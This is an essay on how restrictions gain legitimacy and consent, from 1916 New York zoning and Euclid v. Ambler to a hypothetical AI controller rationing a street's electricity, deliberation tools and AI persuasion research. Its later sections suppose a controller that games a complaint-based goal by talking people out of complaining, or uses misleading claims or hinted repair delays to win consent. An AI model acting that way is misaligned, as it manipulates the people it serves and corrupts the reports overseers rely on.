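New York's problem in the 1910s resembled the overloaded power line. An owner in lower Manhattan gained by filling a lot with as much building as it could hold, but each such building took daylight from the ones around it. The historian Marc Weiss, in Ward and Zunz's *The Landscape of Modernity* (2015), describes how the owners failed to solve this among themselves. In 1913 they learned that the 40-storey Equitable Building would replace a nine-storey one that had burned down. Neighbours tried to negotiate with the owner, without success. After it was built, the head of the city's tax department testified that nearly all the surrounding owners had asked for and received lower tax assessments because the loss of light had reduced their rents.

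The legal response took about three years. Two commissions under the lawyer Edward Bassett studied the problem, and the state legislature let the city's Board of Estimate limit the height and use of buildings and how much of each lot they covered. The board adopted its zoning resolution on 25 July 1916 (Brasuell, 2016, *100 Years Ago Today*).

The resolution set height limits as multiples of street width. In a "two times" district, a wall on a street 100 feet wide could rise 200 feet, and anything higher had to step back from the street. On a large enough lot an owner could still build a very tall tower, which is why the Empire State Building was legal fifteen years later. Owners could work out their limits from the published map and the width of the street, and those limits stayed the same unless the board voted to change the map.

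The merchants of Fifth Avenue wanted the law because garment factories were moving towards their shops, bringing what they called "hordes of factory employees". They would probably have preferred to ban the factories, but no city had yet separated factories from shops and a ban looked unlawful. The Supreme Court had approved height districts in 1909, so the merchants asked for low height limits, which would keep out the tall loft buildings factories used. Downtown, landlords, lenders and insurers wanted to stop new towers from ruining the value of older buildings. More than 50 banks, trust companies and insurers endorsed the law, including Equitable Life, the main occupant of the building that had caused the uproar.

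Many of these businesses had opposed height limits since the 1890s. They accepted them during a property slump, when speculators were weak and owners wanted stability. Weiss thinks the timing mattered a great deal, because zoning reached other big cities during the boom of the 1920s and downtown owners there often fought it. The terms also helped, because the limits applied only to new buildings and a developer who left room for light could still build high.

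In 1918 a developer who led the campaign for zoning claimed that the law had "nearly unanimous approval" from the city's real estate interests, meaning property owners and financiers. By December 1916, 205 of 225 manufacturers in the district around Fifth Avenue had agreed to leave by the time their leases ran out, but the developer's claim does not cover what their workers thought. Still, the law did more than serve its sponsors. In 1922 the city's appeals board refused Equitable Life's request to put up a 19-storey building in midtown without setbacks.

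### The model act

Other cities copied New York, and the federal committee, on which Bassett also sat, turned the practice into a standard procedure. Under the model act, a restriction reached a plot of land in five steps:

1. The state legislature lets cities regulate buildings and land to promote health, safety, morals or the general welfare.
2. A commission of citizens drafts the districts and rules, holds hearings and reports to the city council.
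3. The council gives at least 15 days' public notice, hears anyone who wishes to speak, whether or not they own property, and votes.
4. An owner who would suffer unnecessary hardship can ask a five-member board for a variance, which is permission to depart from the rule. Four members must agree, and the public can see how each one voted.
5. Anyone aggrieved by the board's decision can take it to court within 30 days.

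According to its notes, the committee included the second step so that outside citizens would hold "numerous conferences in all parts of the city" and people would understand and accept the ordinance. A committee of the council's own members could have drafted the rules perfectly well. The notes also explained that the requirement of uniform rules for each class of building within a district was less a legal necessity than a way to assure owners that nobody would single them out.

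Owners wanted stability as well. If the owners of 20 percent of the land in or next to a proposed zoning change protested, the council needed a three-quarters vote to pass it. This gave owners a partial veto that nearby renters did not have. North Carolina had such a rule until legislators repealed it in 2015, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *The 100th Anniversary of the North Carolina Zoning Enabling Act*.

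Variances spared people in unusual situations from severe hardship, but they could also weaken the rules for everyone. By the late 1920s Bassett was complaining that New York's appeals board granted variances indiscriminately, and courts overturned some of them.

### *Euclid v. Ambler*

Landowners could still argue that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional. Ambler Realty owned 68 acres in Euclid, a village of 5,000 to 10,000 people on the edge of Cleveland. In November 1922 the village council adopted an ordinance very similar to New York's, with six classes of use, three of height and four of lot size. Ambler had been holding the land to sell to industry. It claimed that an acre worth about $10,000 for industry was worth no more than $2,500 for housing, although most of its tract remained open to industry.

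Ambler's lawyer, Newton Baker, argued that the village was taking value from some owners and giving it to others for reasons of taste. He added that Cleveland would run short of industrial land if every suburb did the same. According to Case Western Reserve University, the federal trial judge ruled for Ambler in January 1924. The judge wrote that the ordinance would in the end sort people by income.

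The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trial judge by six votes to three in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926). Justice George Sutherland compared zoning to traffic rules, which people would have thought arbitrary before there were cars. He reasoned that a building can be harmless in one place and a nuisance in another, and that courts must leave the choice to the legislature if the case for a district is "fairly debatable". Owners could still challenge a rule as it applied to their own land, but zoning as a whole was very hard to overturn after this decision. A court that treated an AI coordinator in the same way would ask whether the legislature had a reasonable case for it, and would leave voters to decide whether it was a good idea.

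Sutherland presumed that the council spoke for a majority of Euclid's inhabitants, but the people the ordinance kept out lived elsewhere and had no vote there. He described the apartment house among detached homes as often "a mere parasite" on its surroundings. According to Ward and Zunz, zoning across the country was mainly meant to protect residential districts, especially those of single-family houses, and New York's concern with skyscrapers was the exception. The Supreme Court had struck down openly racial zoning in 1917, in a case from Louisville, but towns could still keep people out by excluding the only homes they could afford.

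A rule can therefore have strong support inside a town and still be seriously unfair to people outside it. The same could be true of a rule set by an AI coordinator. If an AI traffic system shortened city residents' journeys by holding commuters in queues at the city limits, residents might happily vote for it even though the commuters had good reason to object.

### Houston's refusals and the states' overrides

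Houston is the only large American city that never adopted zoning. Proposals collapsed under opposition in 1929 and 1937, and zoning then lost straw polls in 1948 and 1962 and a referendum in 1993, according to the Houston Planning and Development Department's *Our History*. The city charter makes adoption unusually hard because it requires either a binding referendum or six months of public comment and debate, Houston Landing reports. The oilman Hugh Roy Cullen called zoning un-American in 1948, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). A campaigner for zoning told the newspaper in 1993 that it would give "the little guy" more say over the land around him.

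Only 52 percent voted against zoning in 1993. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Zoning Rejected Again* (1993) gives the results for selected kinds of precinct:

| Precincts | Voted for zoning (%) | Turnout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income Black | 62.6 | 23.1 |
| Middle-income Anglo | 55.6 | 28.1 |
| Upper-income Anglo | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Predominantly Hispanic | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| Low-income Anglo | 31.8 | 17.6 |
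| Low-income Black | 27.9 | 11.1 |

The bank explains the pattern with a theory from the economist William Fischel. Zoning lets homeowners control nearby open land without paying for it, while the landowners, renters and anyone who would have moved to the area if more homes had been built lose out. This fits the low-income and middle-income precincts well, but it does not obviously explain why the richest precincts also voted no. Precinct totals also cannot show how any individual voted.

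Houston still restricts land use in many ways. Many homes carry private deed restrictions, which bind whoever buys the house. Neighbourhood associations patrol for violations, and since 1965 city lawyers have been able to enforce the restrictions in court. The city introduced mandatory development rules in 1982 and has since limited where hotels can go and required buffers between tall buildings and houses. A deed restriction comes closer than zoning to individual consent, because a buyer can read it before buying, but it cannot control a salvage yard across the road. Houston's voters rejected the broad power of zoning but have lived with many narrower restrictions. A government that wanted an AI coordinator might likewise find it easier to win approval for a list of specific powers than for a general one, though one city is weak evidence for this.

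Some states have begun to take back part of the power they gave to towns. Oregon in 2019 and California in 2021 passed laws requiring cities to allow more than one home on many lots that had been reserved for single houses. Sutherland had allowed for something like this, writing that the general public interest might sometimes outweigh a municipality's.

A century after *Euclid*, who may authorise zoning limits is still an open question. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, tried in 2023 to require denser housing around railway stations and failed. Her Republican opponent Bruce Blakeman, who runs a suburban county on Long Island, had warned of a "suburban uprising". In a 2026 debate he boasted that his policies had raised a $600,000 house to $850,000 in four years. Streetsblog reports a poll from that September in which 53 percent of Long Island voters nonetheless supported letting the state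 override local leaders to build more housing. A pro-housing group paid for the poll, and it covered only 600 people statewide, so actual support on Long Island could easily be below half.

### Voting for a rule and voting for an objective

A New York landowner in 1917 could see on a map what the law required. Suppose a legislature now wants to protect the hundred households' power line, which is 100 kW short at 6 p.m. when each household takes its usual 4 kW. The legislature could pass either of two laws:

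- **Fixed rule:** no household may draw more than 3 kW between 6 and 7 p.m.
- **Objective:** the controller shall keep the line working with the least total discomfort to households.

The objective doesn't specify anyone's limit, although it may well be kinder. Suppose the controller must cut 100 kW in total and estimates that 25 households mind losing power half as much as the other 75 do. How much power each household loses then depends on how the controller's designers measure discomfort.

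If they assume that every kilowatt a household loses hurts it as much as the last one, discomfort is lowest when the whole cut falls on the 25. They lose all 4 kW, every evening, and the other 75 lose nothing. If the designers assume instead that each further kilowatt hurts more than the last, so that discomfort grows with the square of the loss, the controller spreads the cut. It minimises

*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … (for the 25) + 2*r*₂₆² + 2*r*₂₇² + … (for the 75),

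where *r* is what each household loses. At the minimum, one more lost kilowatt would hurt every household equally, so the 75 lose half as much as the 25. The 25 lose 1.6 kW each and the 75 lose 0.8 kW, which adds up to 100. Their limits are 2.4 kW and 3.2 kW.

Both versions comply with the same sentence in the statute, but under one a quarter of the street never has a hot dinner at six, while under the other everyone can cook something. The legislators may never have heard of the assumption that determined which one was used.

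Zoning laws also contained vague objectives. The model act directed councils to lessen congestion, provide light and air, and conserve the value of buildings. But no owner lost anything until the council had turned these objectives into a district on a map after a public hearing. An AI coordinator would turn its objectives into a new limit for each household every hour. For the hundred households, that is 2,400 limits a day, and nobody could hold a hearing with 15 days' notice on each of them.

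The Department of Commerce committee had met a simple form of this problem. Some cities had hastily banned new businesses on any block where at least three-quarters of the buildings were homes. On a block with nine homes and three shops, the ban applies. If one home burns down, eight of the eleven remaining buildings are homes, or 73 percent, so the ban lapses and someone can build a factory. The committee called this a "traveling zone" and warned that courts disliked it, because an owner's legal protection could change with what other owners did. It recommended freezing the count on the day the ordinance passed. A controller whose limits respond to everyone's behaviour is a traveling zone by design, and freezing its limits would stop it from responding, which is its purpose.

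Abiri also draws on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that agencies can in effect make new rules by revising a model, without the public comment a new regulation would require. If the street's engineers switched from one measure of discomfort to the other in a routine update, 25 households could lose their ovens without a vote.

A legislature can still authorise an objective. People sensibly give open-ended instructions to doctors and investment managers, usually within limits and with the freedom to change their minds. A legislature could imitate this with a third kind of law, which sets an objective inside fixed bounds: no household ever falls below 2 kW, none falls below 3 kW on more than one evening in four, and the controller posts each limit by 5 p.m. A household that reads this law can tell the worst that may happen, though not what will happen on a particular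 day. That is probably the most that anyone can knowingly agree to when the details change every hour. Tighter bounds leave less to the controller's discretion, but they also limit how much it can do with its information.

### Fuller's tests

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of what a rule needs to count as law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller concluded that a ruler's rules must be general, public, prospective rather than retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey, and reasonably stable over time, and that officials must actually follow them. He thought most legal systems fall somewhat short on several of these points, but that a complete failure on any one of them means the result isn't law.

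The controller's method does better than the limits it sets. The method can be general, since it applies one procedure to all households, and it can be public and stable if the legislature publishes it and controls updates. The limits, however, are specific to each household and change every evening. Whether notice comes early enough also depends on what people need to plan. A limit posted at five is early enough for someone deciding when to cook, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to buy an electric heater.

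Officials' conduct is the hardest point to check. A New York landowner could measure a neighbour's wall and compare it with the map, but a household with a 2.4 kW limit would need the controller's data about the whole street to check whether the limit followed from the published method.

Drivers already accept speed limits that change, so change alone does not make limits unacceptable. On many motorways, overhead signs lower the speed limit when traffic is heavy, and drivers learn the new limit only when they reach the sign. But everyone on that stretch of road sees the same limit, and it stays within a range that drivers know. The controller's bounded version also keeps its limits within a range, but they differ between neighbours.

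In a later edition Fuller contrasted law with managerial direction. Managers instruct employees in order to achieve the manager's purposes, while law, in his view, gives citizens a settled framework in which to pursue their own. A household under the fixed rule can plan around 3 kW, whereas one under the bare objective waits each afternoon for instructions. That may matter little for one hour of electricity a day. But if the same arrangement governed when people could drive, heat their homes and open their shops, they would be living under something much closer to management than to law, however good the instructions were.

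### The case for personalised law

In *Personalized Law* (2021), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat argue for legal commands that fit the individual, rejecting the idea that a good rule must be the same for everyone. A careful, experienced driver might have a higher speed limit than a risky one on the same road, and each car could display its driver's limit.

Their argument has force because a uniform rule can affect people very unequally. A 3 kW limit is a nuisance to most households but a danger to someone whose medical equipment needs more. Uniform limits also have to be strict enough for the worst cases, so they restrict many people unnecessarily. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) cites their book for the related point that customised rules could be less intrusive for most people, because officials would concentrate on the cases that matter.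 The idea is not entirely new, since some countries set a lower alcohol limit for new drivers and Finland scales certain fines to income.

But personalised rules need personal data. Engel warns that the more personal data a government uses, the more it intrudes on privacy, and that people who object may hide or distort their information. He also expects finely tailored rules to move power from the officials who apply general rules to the people who design the specific ones. On the street, power would move from an engineer whom residents can telephone to whoever chose the measure of discomfort.

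General rules also protect people politically. The American judge Robert Jackson argued in 1949 that officials are less likely to act arbitrarily if they must impose on everyone what they impose on a few, because the majority will then vote them out for a bad rule. With 2,400 separate limits a day, the bad ones may never affect a majority. The safeguard is limited even when rules are general, since zoning rules were uniform within each district and towns still used the districts to keep people out.

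Personalisation seems easiest to defend when legislators name the relevant differences and people can check them, as with an exemption for medical equipment. It is much harder to defend when the system generates the grounds for treating neighbours differently.

### Present legal limits on delegation

German law is strict about who may restrict people. Engel explains that any interference with freedom or property needs explicit authority in a statute, and that the officials who use that authority must owe their posts to a government that Parliament put in office. Private bodies may exercise public power only exceptionally, for instance because they have superior expertise. A company running an AI coordinator could claim such expertise, but Engel points out that private companies built all the leading models, and that the more these models shape rules, the more legislative power passes to their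 makers.

Other German provisions bear on the choice between a rule and an objective. Under the constitution, any statute that lets ministers issue regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. The bare objective for the power line states a purpose and little else, while the bounded version states all three. Germany also amended its federal Administrative Procedure Act in 2017 to allow fully automated administrative decisions, but only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Software could apply the 3 kW rule under that test, but a controller that weighs one household's discomfort against another's would be difficult to justify under it.

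American federal law requires less. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court applied again in 2025. An instruction to minimise discomfort might well satisfy that test.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A government that wanted a compulsory AI coordinator would rely on the last exception, so a legislature would have to authorise the machine's decisions.

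Article 22 would probably still apply if an official approved whatever the system proposed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 hardly applies to a traffic signal that counts cars without identifying anyone, even if it causes long waits, because the signal makes no decision about a particular person's data.

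The EU's AI Act adds duties, such as effective human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or electricity supply. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). A system that only shares out waiting time may fall outside the high-risk category if it has no safety function.

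All these rules assume that the delegate will keep to its mandate, which a legislature cannot take for granted with current AI. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and told them which ethical principle to follow. The answers from Google's Gemini largely followed the assigned principle, while those from Meta's Llama barely changed.

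## Giving the public a say in the goals, and the danger of consent produced by AI

If a legislature orders a controller to keep a power line working with the least total discomfort, someone still has to define discomfort. The legislature could leave that to the engineers or ask the hundred households. Asking the households might produce a better measure, since they know best what makes their evenings uncomfortable. It might also make them more willing to keep to their limits, because they helped to choose the rule.

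Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits this second idea. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites earlier findings that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation had less tax evasion. But farmers who manage to write rules together may have been more cooperative to begin with. The economists designed an experiment to separate the effect of choosing a rule from the character of the people who choose it.

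### An experiment in voting for a fine

The players were 276 students at Brown University, in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired every player with another member of the group, and both decided whether to cooperate or defect. They earned points, at 50 to the dollar:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| You defect | 60 (48 with the fine) | 40 |

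Without the fine, defecting always pays more, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator. Cooperating then pays more if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. If *p* is the probability of that, a player who cares only about points should cooperate when

50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 percent. The fine is therefore weak. It makes cooperation worthwhile only for someone who is nearly certain that the other player will cooperate.

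The players first played ten rounds without the fine, and cooperation fell from 32 percent to 7 percent. Each player then voted on whether to introduce it. The computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether their votes had counted, but not how many people had voted each way, and then played ten more rounds.

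In the first round under the fine, these percentages cooperated:

| | Group's vote introduced the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted yes | 82% (of 55) | 58% (of 33) |
| Players who had voted no | 41% (of 17) | 42% (of 31) |
| All players | 72% (of 72) | 50% (of 64) |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting. Groups that voted for the fine contained more people who wanted it, and those people cooperated more under a fine whether it came from the group or the computer. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared people who had voted the same way. Among players who voted yes, only chance and other people's votes determined where the fine came from. Their cooperation was still 24 percentage points higher when the group had chosen the fine. Among players who voted no, there was no difference.

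Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. The economists attribute 4 of these points to the different mix of voters, 36 to the fine itself, and 14 to the group choosing it. The fine was therefore about 40 percent more effective when the players chose it.

The economists estimate that only about a fifth of the effect comes from players learning from the vote that others in their group wanted to cooperate. To test this, they ran more sessions with 148 students, in which the computer told players whether at least two people in their group had supported the fine. Yes-voters who knew this, but whose fine came from the computer, cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, still well below 82 percent.

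Other checks give weaker support. In the 11 groups that had tied votes and ended up with the fine, cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52 percent where the votes had counted and 44 percent where they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the original data with a different statistical method, but found none in a new experiment where people's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore help mainly when people depend on each other's restraint, as they do when they share a power line or during an epidemic.

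Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results might apply to villages, firms and university departments, but said it was unclear how far they apply to states or nations. A vote that often decides the outcome in a group of four would almost never do so among ten million people. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the computer invited people to vote and then ignored them. Some of the gap in cooperation may reflect annoyance at being ignored rather than satisfaction at being counted. If so, a government that consults the public and ignores the answer could get less cooperation than one that never asks.

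The result for the no-voters matters most for restrictions. Suppose 80 of the hundred households vote for the quarter cut and 20 vote against. If the 20 complied at the laboratory rate of 41 percent, about 12 would cheat, and 11 are enough to trip the line. Compliance rates on a real street would be different, but a fair vote is unlikely to remove the need for enforcement.

### Citizens' assemblies and public meetings

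Most people voting on an AI coordinator would know far less about it than four people voting on a fine after ten rounds of experience. A citizens' assembly is one way to give some of them time to learn. Organisers choose a small group at random so that it resembles the population, and the members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that France, Canada and Iceland have used assemblies for major national decisions. It also reports that discussion can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

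A citizens' assembly leaves out almost everyone, including people who were invited but could not spare the time. Its recommendations are also usually not binding. In 2020, a French assembly of about 150 citizens proposed 149 measures against climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a recent essay that Tessler co-wrote, explains the underlying difficulty using a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin. A democracy wants everyone to take part, everyone to count equally and everyone to think carefully, but it is hard to achieve all three at once. A referendum gains mass participation by giving up careful thought, and an assembly does the opposite. Reaching many of the people affected can also take a long time. The essay describes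 how American patients, doctors and advocates helped to remake the formula for allocating donated kidneys, a process that took 20 years.

Researchers have started using AI to make older forms of participation easier to follow. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, a tool that finds what residents have said about an issue at council meetings and summarises it with references to the original comments. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that their voice was heard in local government rose from 28 to 46 percent after they used the tool, but their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed.

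The participants seem to have judged this sensibly, since a summary gives nobody more power over a council. But a government that measured only whether people felt heard would have recorded a large improvement, so feeling heard is a poor measure of whether an AI coordinator has given people a real say.

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tested decision processes that combined interviews with voting. One participant trusted the process when a proposal passed but questioned its legitimacy when one failed. Others wanted a sentence or two on why a proposal had lost, or wanted to know how the AI was programmed. In one version, seeing how people had voted did the most to make the process seem legitimate. These comments come from a small number of people, but they suggest that showing the vote count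 may do more to help losers accept a result than a well-written summary.

### Polis

Polis is an online tool that lets far more people take part than an assembly does. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which win support in all of them.

On the street, Polis might show that one group prefers the quarter cut, another prefers taking turns, and both want to exempt the dialysis machine. The association could write that exemption into the controller's rules with some confidence. It would still have to choose between the quarter cut and taking turns, because Polis doesn't settle disagreements.

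The best-known example is from Taiwan, where a consultation project called vTaiwan used Polis in 2015 to collect views on how to regulate Uber. The government drew on the points of agreement when it wrote rules for app-based taxis, but it had no legal duty to do so. People also choose whether to join an open online consultation, so those without the time, internet access or interest are missing, and a well-organised group can turn out in large numbers. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that votes on separate statements reveal little about people's reasons.

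Language models can read those reasons, but participants still have to write them and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate in their place to save them this effort. This might widen participation, but a person whose representative agrees to a limit has not personally agreed to it. Dal Bó and colleagues did not test whether people cooperate more when an AI representative votes on their behalf.

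### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It asks a small group, usually five people, to agree on a written statement about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election.
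3. The participants rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those.
5. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, paying a bonus for statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the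 opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI.

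By the researchers' measure, the machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then recruited a sample of 200 people that resembled the UK population for three one-hour online sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of it. This was an experiment, and no public body had agreed to act on the statements.

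Critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such tools take the politics out of political questions. In the power line example, everyone would probably endorse "we should share the burden fairly", but that statement doesn't settle whether 25 households go without an oven.

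The designers of a mediator also have to decide how to combine people's rankings. They can treat everyone's preferences equally or give extra weight to the people who object most. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* presents this flexibility as an advantage, since anyone can inspect the method and adjust it to a different idea of fairness. But someone still has to choose the method, and participants who see only the finished statement may not know there was a choice.

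Some people may also avoid discussions that use AI. Respondents in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) were less willing to join a discussion that used AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. Tessler's participants, by contrast, had already agreed to take part in a study. People may well like an AI mediator after trying it, but if those who distrust AI never join, the discussion will leave out the people with the strongest doubts about an AI coordinator.

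### Public input into the rules of AI models

An AI coordinator would probably rely on a general-purpose model whose maker has already set many of the rules for its behavior. Some companies have asked the public about those rules. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes several such efforts: Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for the constitution of its Claude models, Meta held trial citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI paid for research on democratic ways to govern AI. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries about its rulebook for models and changed some passages in response.

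In each case, participants' opinions and votes produced recommendations or a draft set of rules. The company chose the questions and could accept, change or ignore the result. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI developers suggesting that companies tend to hold quick consultations on narrow points rather than involve the public when they decide what to build. For example, a company might ask the public how its model should discuss electricity rationing, but not whether it should sell the model to grid operators.

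The relevant public is also hard to identify. A model that people use for medical advice in one country and traffic control in another affects too many groups for any panel of 1,000 to represent. The residents of one street are much easier to identify, so the people who live under an AI coordinator may be better placed to set its goals than the customers of the company that built the model.

### AI as a persuader

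All these methods collect citizens' opinions. An AI coordinator that can talk to every citizen may also be able to change those opinions, including the ones about the coordinator.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI could become more persuasive than people because it never tires, has no reputation to protect, and can draft many replies and choose the most effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against human experts in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They reported the results in a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

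In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated the position again. The software randomly assigned each participant a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that talked about something non-political. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The human experts included world championship debaters, who could choose their topics, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

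In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Every comparison group did worse:

| Persuader | Points behind AI |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The advantage may have come from making more claims. As the last row shows, unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people suspected a persuader of lying had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

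In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger for about 14 minutes, whereas many citizens would leave such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether people would accept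 a real restriction.

An effect that fades can still decide a vote. Suppose the hundred households' support for a controller is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes. The vote is tied. If every household talks to the AI and moves 13.9 points towards yes, about 14 more households vote yes, and the controller wins by 64 to 36. If the shift later shrinks to 1.9 points, support falls to about 52, but the controller is already in place. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and not everyone would talk to the AI, but a vote held the same evening could still record a gain in support that mostly disappears within a year.

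### When persuasion defeats consent

Consent has to be voluntary and informed, and persuasion can help with both. If the controller truthfully tells a household that drawing 1 kW less will prevent blackouts, and the household changes its mind, its consent is better informed than its refusal was. Rejecting such persuasion merely because it came from an AI would leave people less informed.

Persuasion makes consent invalid when it takes away the knowledge or freedom that consent needs. The controller might announce that late dinners will last a month when it forecasts three years. It might mention lower bills but leave out that it records when people are at home. It might hint that households that object will wait longest for repairs. A human official who did any of these things would also fail to obtain valid consent.

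A household also cannot take the controller's interest into account if the controller's message seems to come from a neighbour. A label would fix this, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. People have a right to know who is trying to persuade them, even if knowing rarely changes their minds.

A harder case is a system that tells no lies but makes 37 accurate claims in a quarter of an hour, all favoring one side. A household that agrees after such a conversation has probably consented, provided it could hear the other side and take its time. Political campaigns also select their facts, and people who vote for the winner have still made a choice. But if false claims would have persuaded the household about as well, its agreement is poor evidence that the plan is good, and a high approval rate would mostly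 reflect how persuasive the system is.

Persuasion is more concerning when the persuader also controls the electricity. A controller could give each household a different argument in private, whereas opponents can hear a politician's speech and answer it. It would also have data on when each family eats and which limits the family has complained about. If engineers measured discomfort by counting complaints, the controller could improve its score either by sharing electricity better or by talking people out of complaining. Such a goal could lead it to choose persuasion even if it had no aim of gaining power.

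One precaution is to stop whoever runs the AI coordinator from campaigning for it. British law similarly restricts ministers and public bodies from publishing material about a referendum in the 28 days before the vote. A legislature could let the coordinator answer factual questions, require all its standard messages to be published, and leave the case for and against it to others. This rule would be difficult to enforce, because even a factual answer can emphasise one side. It would also do little to limit the influence of the company that built the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides of a debate use the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

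### The case for public contestation

Cohen and Suzor argue that people need ways to challenge decisions from outside, as well as orderly discussion. A consultation can reach consensus because the organiser left out the people who would have objected, or the question they would have raised. Those in power also have more reason to respond if somebody can embarrass them, take them to court or remove them.

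They set out three requirements for effective public challenge. People must be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or expertise to take on a technology company alone. Power must be divided, so that the body making a decision does not also control every way of disputing it. People also need information from independent sources. On the street, this would mean a residents' group that can raise money and put its own questions on the ballot, and an outside engineer who can read the line's meters.

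Independent information becomes more important if AI is a skilled persuader. Hackenburg's participants could not tell which claims were false, but a rival group with its own engineer could check them and publish the errors. Such groups could also use AI themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasive AI might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, although that depends on who has access to the best systems.

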